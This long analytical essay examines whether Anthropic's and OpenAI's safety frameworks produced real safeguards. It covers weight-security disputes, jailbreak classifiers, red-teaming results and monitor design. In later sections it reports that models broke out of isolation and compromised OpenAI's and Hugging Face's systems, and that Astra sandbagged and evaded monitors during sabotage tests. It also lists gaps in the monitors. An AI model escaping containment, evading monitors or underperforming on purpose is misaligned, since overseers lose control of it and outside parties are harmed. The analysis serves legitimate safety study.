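### Greenblatt's criticism

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change the day after Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections. He argued that it might not be minor, because nobody outside the company knew how many employees it covered. Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes model weights. If this includes every way of working with the weights except through a tightly restricted interface, much of the technical staff might have access or be able to request it.

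Greenblatt thought the change could also weaken protection against outsiders. Criminal groups often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, which lets them do whatever that employee can do. He doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against such groups if its own employees could steal the weights.

Anthropic's requirement that a second person approve access to the weights is a partial answer, since a criminal with one stolen account would still need someone else's approval. But the requirement also makes theft harder for a dishonest employee, so if it works well, it is less clear why Anthropic needed to exclude such employees from the standard.

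Greenblatt was also concerned that staff would find it harder to hold Anthropic to its promise. An employee who understands security can judge how well the weights are protected by thinking about how to steal them. Finding an easy way would have been evidence under the old wording that Anthropic was not meeting its standard, but under the new wording it may not be if the employee has access to the relevant systems.

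Greenblatt also disagreed with Anthropic's reasons for the change. He thought someone might steal a model for its commercial value, and it could then spread to people who would use it to make weapons. He was more concerned about AI research, because ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model below the ASL-4 threshold.

Under version 2.2, that threshold was very high. Anthropic defined it using "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The company estimated that the effective compute used to train leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model reached AI R&D-5 if it could cause two years of such growth in one:

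35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold in a year

A model just below this level could still greatly speed up a rival's research, yet Anthropic would not have had to protect it from employees with access or from a state that targeted the company. Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that security was not very important at the weapons threshold, but he thought it was crucial well before a model reached AI R&D-5.

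He did not think weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was a very serious danger in itself, and he thought other companies had made worse security commitments. His larger complaint was that outsiders had to trust Anthropic.

### Was Anthropic already breaking its policy?

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security, or an equally good stopgap, once the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic's security already met the old standard by then, the company had no obvious reason to change the standard days before the launch. Greenblatt's most serious suspicion was that its security met only the new standard, in which case Anthropic might have been breaking its policy until 14 May.

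He also set out ways in which Anthropic might have complied throughout:

- It may have met the old standard temporarily, with measures that would have cost too much to keep. It could also have deleted any weights outside secure storage until it changed the policy.
- A late security review, possibly one that the policy did not require, may have found a problem. Anthropic could then have used temporary measures until it changed the policy.
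- It may have decided that the model needed ASL-3 only after 14 May. Greenblatt hoped that this was wrong, since it would mean that Anthropic made the decision no more than eight days before the release. He thought it would be especially bad if the company had delayed its tests until it had lowered the standard.

Alternatively, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who settle ambiguities in the policy, may always have read the insider requirement narrowly. In that case, the May change may just have put their reading in writing.

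But Anthropic did not describe the change as a clarification. It acknowledged that it had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" explicitly, and said that the update excluded a wider group. Greenblatt's explanations could mean that Anthropic did not break the old requirement, but Anthropic still lowered it.

### Does "insider" include a cloud company's staff?

The May change led to another dispute in November 2025. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic's security could be no better than that of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres hold copies of the weights. His argument had four steps:

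1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against "corporate espionage teams", and it made no exception for teams at its cloud providers.
2. If a senior executive at one of these providers supported a theft, such a team could get physical access to a machine with Claude's weights. It might alter the access logs, for example, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine.
3. A competent team with physical control of the machine could probably extract the weights. Anthropic had published a paper on how to make this much harder, but most of the measures in it were not standard practice in data centres.
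4. Anthropic was therefore probably violating its policy.

Habryka did not think the case fell under the policy's exception for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. In his view, the attack would not require the novel methods that Anthropic associated with those groups, and if Amazon and Google were strong enough to count, far more than ten organisations would qualify.

He estimated a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year, and he did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless. He mainly wanted to know whether the policy meant anything.

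Clinton and Karnofsky offered different defences. Clinton first cited the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic says it applies in every cloud environment, but in a later email he told Habryka that the May change addressed the concern. Karnofsky cited the May change from the start and argued that the standard did not cover this threat. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such theft before AI became much more capable.

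The May change excluded only insiders with access, so it answers Habryka only if the staff of a cloud company can count as Anthropic's insiders. Three possible definitions came up in the discussion:

| Definition of an insider with access | Cloud staff who can reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights | Must Anthropic protect the weights from them? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees, and at most its contractors | Outsiders | Yes |
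| Anyone with physical or digital access to machines that process the weights | Insiders | No |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights, at any company | Not insiders with access | Yes |

Habryka supported the narrowest definition, which he said matched the understanding of everyone he had asked outside Anthropic. He argued that under a broader definition, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival company's chief executive, ask for a promise not to use them, and still comply. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would include 2,000 to 3,000 people, while the people he had asked expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100.

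Karnofsky defined insiders by their authorised access, citing the US government's cybersecurity agency. He argued that insiders are hard to protect against wherever they work, and that a company has its own reasons to limit their number and vet them. He did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights.

That answer made the excluded group smaller, but it also weakened his defence, because a standard that excludes only authorised people still covers an espionage team with no permission to use the weights. Karnofsky then guessed that such a team would struggle to get the weights out, though he was not personally confident of this. Even after asking around, he could not explain why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights" when he had understood it to mean authorised access to the weights themselves.

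The wording favours Habryka's reading. Anthropic's definitions of insider risk applied to "internal employees", and a separate requirement covered partners' data centres. Anthropic also justified the May change by saying that only a small number of employees might be able to steal the weights, which is no reason to exclude the staff of three other companies. Habryka was about 75% confident that a neutral third party would agree with him. Karnofsky was unconvinced, but said he would argue for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy.

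Habryka could still be wrong about the security itself, because Anthropic may have protections in these data centres that it cannot discuss. Those protections would support Clinton's first defence, that the weights are safe there, but not the claim that Anthropic never promised to protect the weights from such a team.

### Two goals under one name

In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that there had been confusion about what Anthropic was trying to achieve with ASL-3 security. People disagreed about whether the standard required that even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights be unable to steal them.

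Karnofsky considered the stricter goal unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Meeting it might have required the company to have a second person inspect every command that a researcher runs on the weights, or to make researchers work without internet access. He thought the easier goal was achievable but not very ambitious.

His account makes it more plausible that some staff had been working towards the easier goal all along, and that the May change surprised them less than it surprised outsiders. But the October 2024 wording was closer to the stricter goal, because it excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic chose an easier standard that it could meet in time over an ambitious one that it probably could not.

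Anthropic did lower the security requirement before meeting it, although the change was limited. The standard still covered criminal gangs, terrorist groups and outside corporate spies, and Anthropic had a reasonable argument that dishonest employees add little to the risk from amateur weapon-makers. That argument would have been more persuasive in October 2024, when the company was rewriting the whole standard and did not yet have to meet it. Instead, Anthropic made the change eight days before it announced the protections and did not say how many employees the change affected, so outsiders could not tell whether it had reconsidered the threat or run out of time.

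## Would the safeguards have been built without the requirement?

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have built its classifiers to the same standard without the policy. In February 2026 he wrote that the company's models resist weapons-related jailbreaks better than they would have without "something very much like the RSP". In his account, researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to stop jailbreaks.

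There is reasonable evidence for his view of the classifiers. The case is weaker for security, where Anthropic had other good reasons to act.

### Getting a filter into a product

A small group can invent a classifier. When Anthropic set up a Safeguards Research Team after releasing its method, it named ten people, nine of them co-authors of the classifier paper. Running the classifiers on real traffic takes many more people, and Karnofsky listed the work involved:

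- building the classifiers into the systems that serve Claude
- keeping those systems fast and cheap
- updating them whenever the classifiers change
- handling customers' complaints about false positives
- deciding which customers get an exemption
- getting cloud partners to run the same filters under the same rules

Building safeguards falls to teams that have different managers, other priorities and their own ideas about what is dangerous. The work has to go right almost everywhere, because an attacker needs only one weak route. If six teams each have an 80% chance of doing their part properly, all six succeed only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). If each team's chance rises to 95%, all six succeed 74% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a policy that makes each team slightly more reliable could make the whole system much more reliable.

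Complaints about false positives could stall the work. A drug company might threaten to leave because the classifier keeps blocking its virologists. The sales team would know what the contract is worth, and an engineer could raise the blocking threshold that afternoon. A few more attacks would then succeed, but nobody on either team would see them. Each team could make a sensible decision for its own customers, but after a dozen such decisions the filter would stop very little.

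At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer takes part in decisions like these and meets regularly with staff from many departments. The officer can point to a published goal that the company's leaders support and can look for a narrower solution, such as exempting a few named researchers. Karnofsky advised on many of these questions and reported to the officer. He recalled that when people proposed weakening a filter, someone often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update to the safeguards report.

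The arrangement did not stop Anthropic from leaving the filters off for its contractors for eleven months, because nobody had noticed the problem and so the officer could not coordinate work on it.

### Evidence from before the launch

Karnofsky wrote his account after the classifiers had succeeded, when it was easy to credit the policy. But Anthropic had described much the same process in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024), eight months before the classifier paper. At the time, the company planned to expand its research on classifiers to protect Claude on its own website and on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. It had found that the work required "a high level of central coordination", and that strong support from executives had been essential because safety competed with other priorities.

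Ten days later Nick Joseph, a co-founder who led the first and largest stage of model training, gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. He said the policy put safety teams "under the same pressure as our product teams", because Anthropic could not earn money from an ASL-3 model until it could deploy the model safely. Someone from a safety team asked him roughly every week when ASL-3 would arrive. Their deadline was the point when a model reached a certain level of capability, so they could not know how long they had.

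Joseph also described the ASL-3 precautions as "very costly and difficult-to-implement", and liked that Anthropic could wait until it needed them. This is useful evidence about what the company would have done without the requirement, because an executive who was glad to postpone the precautions probably would not have volunteered for them at that point. Joseph did caution that the policy was not his direct responsibility.

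Two later documents also link the classifiers to the policy. Sharma and colleagues wrote in a first-page footnote to their paper that they did the work as part of Anthropic's RSP commitments. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic reserved the right to turn off the ASL-3 measures for a model if it later found that the model did not cross the threshold. It would have had less reason to reserve that right if it had wanted the measures regardless of the requirement.

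Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who worked for Anthropic when they gave it, and they had an interest in believing that the policy worked. Karnofsky, for example, wanted the next version of the policy to rely on the same kind of pressure.

Mrinank Sharma, who led the classifier research, has since left Anthropic, and his quoted remarks do not show whether the policy was the reason the company built the classifiers. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the safety team constantly faces pressures "to set aside what matters most". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, he wrote in his resignation letter that he felt lucky to have worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and to have put them into production. His complaint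 is equally consistent with the view that safety work needs a firm commitment to survive and the view that Anthropic's commitment was not firm enough.

### Other reasons to build them

Anthropic had begun some of the security work before the first RSP. In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), it reported that it was introducing two-party controls and two published standards for secure software development. In 2024 it expected the share of its employees working on security to keep growing as models became "more economically valuable to attackers", a commercial reason that would have applied without any safety framework.

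Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to change every aspect of its employees' daily work, and researchers tend to resist controls that slow them down. Its security team reported that the targets in its Responsible Scaling Policy were especially valuable for setting priorities and motivating the changes. The policy probably affected which controls Anthropic built, and how soon, more than whether it took security seriously. The limits on outgoing data, which were not in its October 2024 plan, are the most likely example of a control the policy affected.

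Expected regulation gave Anthropic another reason to act early. In 2023 the company suggested that the US government require AI companies to meet security standards to win federal contracts. It pointed out that software firms had invested heavily in security after a 2021 executive order imposed a similar requirement.

Political pressure over misuse also came before the policy. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) came out five days after the company joined voluntary commitments at the White House, which included internal and external security testing. Joseph regarded those commitments as standard industry practice. The commitments may explain why Anthropic tested for dangerous abilities, but not why it accepted a filter that added almost a quarter to its computing costs.

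Reputation is a stronger rival explanation, because a company that presents itself as careful would suffer badly if Claude helped someone make a weapon. But this motive is hard to separate from the policy. Karnofsky originally hoped that companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had published. Without one, Anthropic would have had less to be embarrassed about until something went wrong.

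Someone might well have published a comparable method within a year or two anyway, since Anthropic was already running a simpler classifier in 2023 and many researchers were studying jailbreaks. The government testers who attacked Anthropic's defences also deserve some of the credit for their robustness. Anthropic acknowledged that the testers' work "materially improved" the security of its systems. But the testers were improving safeguards that Anthropic had already chosen to build, and neither they nor other researchers could make its product teams accept the drawbacks.

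### The comparison with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

If the requirement mattered, companies with equally dangerous models but no such requirement in force should have built weaker safeguards. Greenblatt compared Anthropic with OpenAI and Google in May 2025, in the post where he criticised Anthropic's change to its security standard. As far as he could tell, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Claude Opus 4 to cross the ASL-3 threshold, and both had much worse mitigations.

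He had no obvious wish to flatter Anthropic. But he made the point in passing, without setting out his evidence, and each company had reached its own conclusion about its model:

| Model | Developer's judgment in spring 2025 | Consequence under its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out that it needed ASL-3 | ASL-3 deployment and security measures |
| o3 | Below OpenAI's "High" threshold, though close to it | No formal report on safeguards |
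| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below Google's threshold for help with weapons | No heightened safeguards required for weapons |

All three companies had safety frameworks, so Greenblatt's comparison is better evidence about what makes a requirement take effect than about whether having a framework matters. OpenAI reported that several of its tests placed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Such a model would probably have failed Anthropic's test, which required it to be comfortably below the threshold. The comparison therefore somewhat supports the idea that Anthropic built more because its rule put the burden of proof on the company.

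The contrast with OpenAI was also smaller than "much worse" might suggest. Although its framework did not require a safeguards report for o3, OpenAI introduced a monitor that could block the model's answers about biological and chemical threats. In a check against 309 unsafe conversations, which testers had flagged after about a thousand hours of work, the monitor caught all but four (98.7%). OpenAI acknowledged that the check did not simulate attackers who change their approach after being blocked, and it relied on human monitoring to deal with them. Anthropic had run a much harder test by paying people to attack its prototype while the classifiers were running.

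OpenAI built its monitor before its framework required one. The framework may still have influenced that decision, since OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold soon and was investing more in safeguards to prepare.

Google is harder to assess. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the safety report that normally accompanies a new model. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke the company's public promises. Outsiders could compare only the protections each company had disclosed, and Google may have had others.

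A deeper problem is that the same concern could explain both the policy and the safeguards. People who worry about biological weapons are more likely both to write a strict policy and to build a good filter. Anthropic's staff would still have been worried if the company had never written the policy.

Comparing two Anthropic models partly avoids this problem. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day as Claude Opus 4 but under the weaker ASL-2 Standard. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could rule out that Sonnet 4 had crossed the threshold too. The same company, with the same worries, applied its strongest protections only where it judged that its policy required them. This suggests that the policy led to the protections, although Sonnet 4 was presumably less dangerous, so Anthropic would have had some reason to treat it differently even without the policy.

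Other companies have since introduced classifiers for biological weapons as well, so without its policy Anthropic might have built them later rather than never.

### Was it the best use of the effort?

Karnofsky was "pretty uncertain" whether stopping jailbreaks on these subjects deserved all the energy it received, since Anthropic might have reduced more risk by making Claude moderately robust across a wider range of subjects. He also did not think novices with chemical or biological weapons were the gravest danger from AI, but he thought Anthropic had gained skills it could use against worse dangers.

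His doubt makes the causal claim slightly more believable. If someone closely involved is unsure that the work deserved its priority on the merits, something besides its merits probably helped it get that priority. His doubt also means that the policy's influence was not necessarily good, because a commitment can also hold a company to a poor choice.

### What would settle the question

Anthropic's files probably contain the most useful evidence. Requests for staff and computing power from 2023 to 2025 would show whether managers cited the policy to justify the classifier work, and whether they had turned down similar requests before the policy existed. Launch plans for Claude Opus 4 would show whether the release depended on the classifiers being ready. Records of disputes over exemptions and false positives would be even more useful, especially if a product team wanted a looser classifier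 and the Responsible Scaling Officer refused. An outside reviewer could read these files and publish a conclusion without revealing how the classifiers work.

Anthropic's defences against cyber misuse offer another comparison, because the company removed cyberattacks from its required ASL-3 testing in October 2024 but still considered them a serious risk. If those defences improved as quickly as its biology filters over the following year, concern alone may have been enough to get the filters built. If they improved more slowly, the requirement probably made a difference, though the greater harm a biological weapon could cause would explain some of the gap.

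The 2026 rewrite of the policy may also provide a test. Joseph thought the pressure came from the prospect of a blocked launch. Karnofsky thought most of it came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that its leaders had publicly committed to a goal, so anyone who put the goal at risk would meet resistance. Anthropic has now replaced many of its hard commitments with public goals and promises to grade its progress on them openly. If Karnofsky is right, work on those goals should continue at a similar pace. He was fairly optimistic, but said people inside the company were still debating whether the new goals would be as powerful as the old commitments. The weapons classifiers can't be used for this test, because Anthropic is still committed to keeping them.

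## Did other developers' frameworks lead to new safeguards?

OpenAI's framework led to new safeguards, although it was not the only reason for them. The company expanded its biological safeguards in July 2025, when it first treated a model as dangerous enough to need them, and built a larger set of protections against cyberattacks in 2026. The strongest example is GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. But OpenAI had a second reason to tighten its controls on Astra, because some of its other models had broken into an outside company's systems shortly before.

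Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below the level for weapons, so that release can't show what the requirement would have led to. The release also doesn't establish how Google handled its later models, up to Gemini 4. Anyone judging Google's later models, or Meta and xAI, would have to start from those companies' own documents rather than OpenAI's record.

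### "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds that trigger safeguards, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In biology, a High model could help a novice cause severe harm with a known pathogen, and a Critical model could help an expert trying to create a new one.

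OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized" leaves about as much room for judgment as "highly unlikely" does in Anthropic's standard. OpenAI adopted it in April 2025, replacing a rule that it could deploy only models with a risk score of "medium" or lower after mitigations. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

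### The biological safeguards of 2025

Three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI still applied the High safeguards as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 in May.

OpenAI and outside biosecurity experts first worked through how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. They looked for steps where failure would stop or long delay an attacker, and where AI could help the attacker most. They concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, so OpenAI focused on universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic had. OpenAI also guarded against experts working with known pathogens, a threat its High threshold did not cover.

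The company's rules sort biological content into three main classes:

- weaponization, which has hardly any legitimate use, such as getting around the checks on orders of synthetic DNA
- high-risk dual-use help, which would let someone design, modify, grow or release a self-replicating agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine
- low-risk material, such as general explanations that wouldn't enable anyone to do laboratory work

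OpenAI trained the model to refuse weaponization requests and never to give detailed, usable help with dual-use work. A separate, fast classifier checks whether each conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which class the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. These monitors check the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

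The arrangement resembles the cascade that Anthropic described six months later, but OpenAI's first stage looks for biology content instead of suspicious content. It sends all of that content to the second stage, including homework questions. This uses more computation, but an attacker can't avoid the second stage just by sounding innocent.

OpenAI tested each layer separately:

| Layer | Test material | Harmful or relevant content handled correctly | Share of flags that were right |
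|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own training | Prompts from expert testers | 87.9% | Does not apply |
| Model's own training | Adversarial prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% | Does not apply |
| Topic classifier | Sample resembling real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

A rough calculation shows what the layers might achieve together. The model gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the expert testers' prompts. If the layers failed independently, the two monitors would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, of those answers. The share reaching the user would be:

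0.121 × (1 − 0.80) = about 2.4%

Skilled attackers would probably do better than this, because they look for wording that gets past every layer at once. The figures also come from different test sets. But the reasoning monitor's test included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so the monitor may catch a larger share of attempts in ordinary use.

### How testers attacked ChatGPT agent

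Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked ChatGPT agent before its release. Of their 179 submissions, 16 scored above OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI said it either fixed the problem in each case or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. It did not say how many fell into each group, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 16 submissions were real failures.

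In four rounds of testing, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found seven universal attacks, all of which also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. AISI had much more help than an ordinary attacker, including OpenAI's policy text and the reasoning of its monitors. OpenAI said AISI could also use models with some guardrails removed and switch off individual defences to test the others. OpenAI patched all seven attacks, but had not yet given AISI the updated system for further testing when it published the system card.

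FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities that let it get past some layers of safeguards but not all. It thought the model resisted biological jailbreaks better than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the defence relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

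OpenAI tested its ability to catch persistent attackers by sending two days of the testers' traffic to its enforcement team. Every tester active in those two days was queued for human review, and staff banned all their accounts. This is encouraging, although a patient attacker would probably be harder to spot than a professional tester sending one dangerous request after another.

In another trial, people with scientific training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on producing anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. They used ordinary search tools for one quiz and had ChatGPT agent for the other. The average abrin score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. The average anthrax score was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it.

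OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, and the results suggest there wasn't one. They don't rule out a modest benefit, particularly on abrin. An hour is also a poor substitute for the weeks or months in OpenAI's own threat model, during which a real attacker could ask new questions whenever something went wrong.

NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence of danger. The praise seems fair, and OpenAI made the same decision for the reasoning version of GPT-5. It is less clear how much the framework contributed. OpenAI had already put a monitor on o3, though its framework did not require one, and it said the agent's safeguards came from more than a year of work. The High rating probably had more effect on how widely and strictly OpenAI applied the safeguards than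 on whether it built them.

### From biology to hacking

Cyber safeguards are harder to design because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. A security team has to find flaws before it can fix them, and may need to attack its own network to do so. An AI agent can also carry out a cyberattack itself, so a company has to watch what the model does as well as what it writes.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company released its first model with a High cyber rating in February 2026. A news summary titled *GPT-5.4 System Card* traces the safeguards to GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model from that month, and says OpenAI extended them to the general-purpose GPT-5.4 in March.

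OpenAI strengthened its safeguards again with GPT-5.6 by adding activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content, much as Anthropic's probes do. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that if a classifier detects a worrying pattern while the model is writing, the system stops showing the answer and runs a separate check. It blocks the answer if the check confirms the danger and resumes it otherwise. A false alarm from the classifier therefore delays the answer briefly but doesn't block it.

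OpenAI applies this pause only to higher-risk uses, but every conversation goes through a two-stage monitor like the one in ChatGPT agent. For users OpenAI has not vetted, the system also restricts some defensive work, such as searching for vulnerabilities at scale or chaining several exploits.

Security professionals can apply for Daybreak, a vetted access programme with looser limits. In OpenAI's tests with the default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows a flaw is real. With the Daybreak Blue setting, it completed 92%. For authorised test attacks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

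The default setting therefore blocks nearly all of this work, including the legitimate part. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Approval does not remove all the limits, since even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of arbitrary cyber work. Under the programme, the safeguard also depends on OpenAI's vetting and the security of approved customers' accounts. Individual members must turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue.

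### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to gain full control from an ordinary account. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges.

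OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra was still only High, but it rated the model Critical, which required more work. This is good evidence that developers don't always interpret thresholds in their own favour, although the Critical rating did not prevent OpenAI from selling the model once it judged the safeguards sufficient.

The Critical rating also required OpenAI to have safeguards for its own use of Astra. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and restricted access to them. It also required new alignment tests before internal use and a period of limited use before more staff could run Astra as a coding agent. A monitor now watches all of Astra's tool use inside the company and can page a human, who can stop the work. OpenAI paused noncompliant workloads until they met the requirements.

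For outside users, OpenAI added a similar monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. It can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. OpenAI said the monitor took significant computing power to run.

This monitor has several gaps. It runs alongside the agent, so Astra can do damage before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI does not use it in the Chat Completions API, one of its interfaces for developers, because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. Some requests through another interface carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can flag them but can't link them to each other or pause the work automatically.

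Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI had to push Astra to do this, and in other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, a monitor that relies partly on a model's reasoning gives less protection if the model can hide that reasoning.

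### Did Astra's misuse safeguards hold?

OpenAI first tested how well Astra resisted jailbreaks without its monitors:

| Subject of the jailbreak | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Severe biological misuse | 10.3% | 98.2% |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement because attacker programs wrote the prompts to beat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise the attacks in the test.

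The cyber figure also shows why OpenAI needs other layers. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 prompts would have an 83% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and an attack may need more than one harmful answer, but a determined user can try far more than 20 prompts.

OpenAI then tested the model and its safeguards together. One part of its automated red-teaming, which used about 200,000 GPU-hours, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which were that it unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model capable enough to be useful.

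The outside result is less reassuring because OpenAI's own search had found working attacks. Its internal testers could see Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which made attacks easier to find. The private companies had some extra help, including feedback on which layer had blocked them, but OpenAI did not say how much time they spent.

SecureBio tested the biological safeguards with some requests that it thought a model should refuse and others that it thought a model should answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. OpenAI therefore gained some of the protection by accepting more false positives.

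OpenAI's description of what the safeguards achieve has also become more modest. In July 2025 it claimed that "users cannot cause severe harm" through the routes in its biological threat model while the safeguards were in place, though it accepted that someone might find a new universal jailbreak. In September 2026 it described the aim for general users as "meaningful friction". The newer description is more believable and close to Anthropic's "significant obstacles". But the phrase "sufficiently minimized" is so vague that OpenAI could use either description to argue that it had reduced the risk to that level.

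### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's most serious documented failure happened during internal tests in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

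OpenAI replied that Astra had no part in the incident and that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. This is plausible but a limited defence, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do and was relying on isolation to contain them, which failed. Anthropic's contractors also used models without the protections that ordinary customers had, though by mistake.

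The incident does not clearly show that OpenAI broke its framework. Its promise about High models concerned deployment, and safeguards become mandatory during development only at the Critical level. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. The failure therefore points to a weakness in the requirement, because a model below Critical could still do serious damage during a test.

OpenAI later built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that its agents had been running. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model was reliable in other settings.

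The incident also makes it harder to credit the framework for Astra's safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, cites the incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical as signs of growing risk. OpenAI says it imposed strict controls on training and testing after the incident, then strengthened them when it realised that Astra might cross the threshold. It also paused some training to do this work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools.

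### GPT-6.2 Astra's weaker refusals

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, with the same Critical cyber and High biological ratings as its predecessor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported that the new models had become worse at resisting some jailbreaks, and that OpenAI had adjusted what they refuse in high-risk cases to compensate. He welcomed OpenAI's openness about this but thought the adjustment only partly solved the problem.

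SecureBio, an outside tester, found a related fault before the release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing an early version of the model with its separate biological classifiers turned off. That version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. The updated model refused every request in that test.

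Versions with the full production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so the classifiers were compensating for a weakness in the model's training, as they should in a layered defence. A developer also has to test the layers separately, because testing only the finished product would not have revealed that one of them had nearly stopped working.

There is less published outside evidence on cyber misuse. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers both models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so it helps show why the models need strong safeguards but not whether those safeguards work.

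### What followed the ratings

The best evidence that the framework made a difference comes from OpenAI's cheaper models. In September 2026, the company rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna High for cyber and gave them the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models, while Astra got the stronger Critical protections. In November, it rated GPT-6.2 Sol Critical and said, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to that model and GPT-6.2 Astra.

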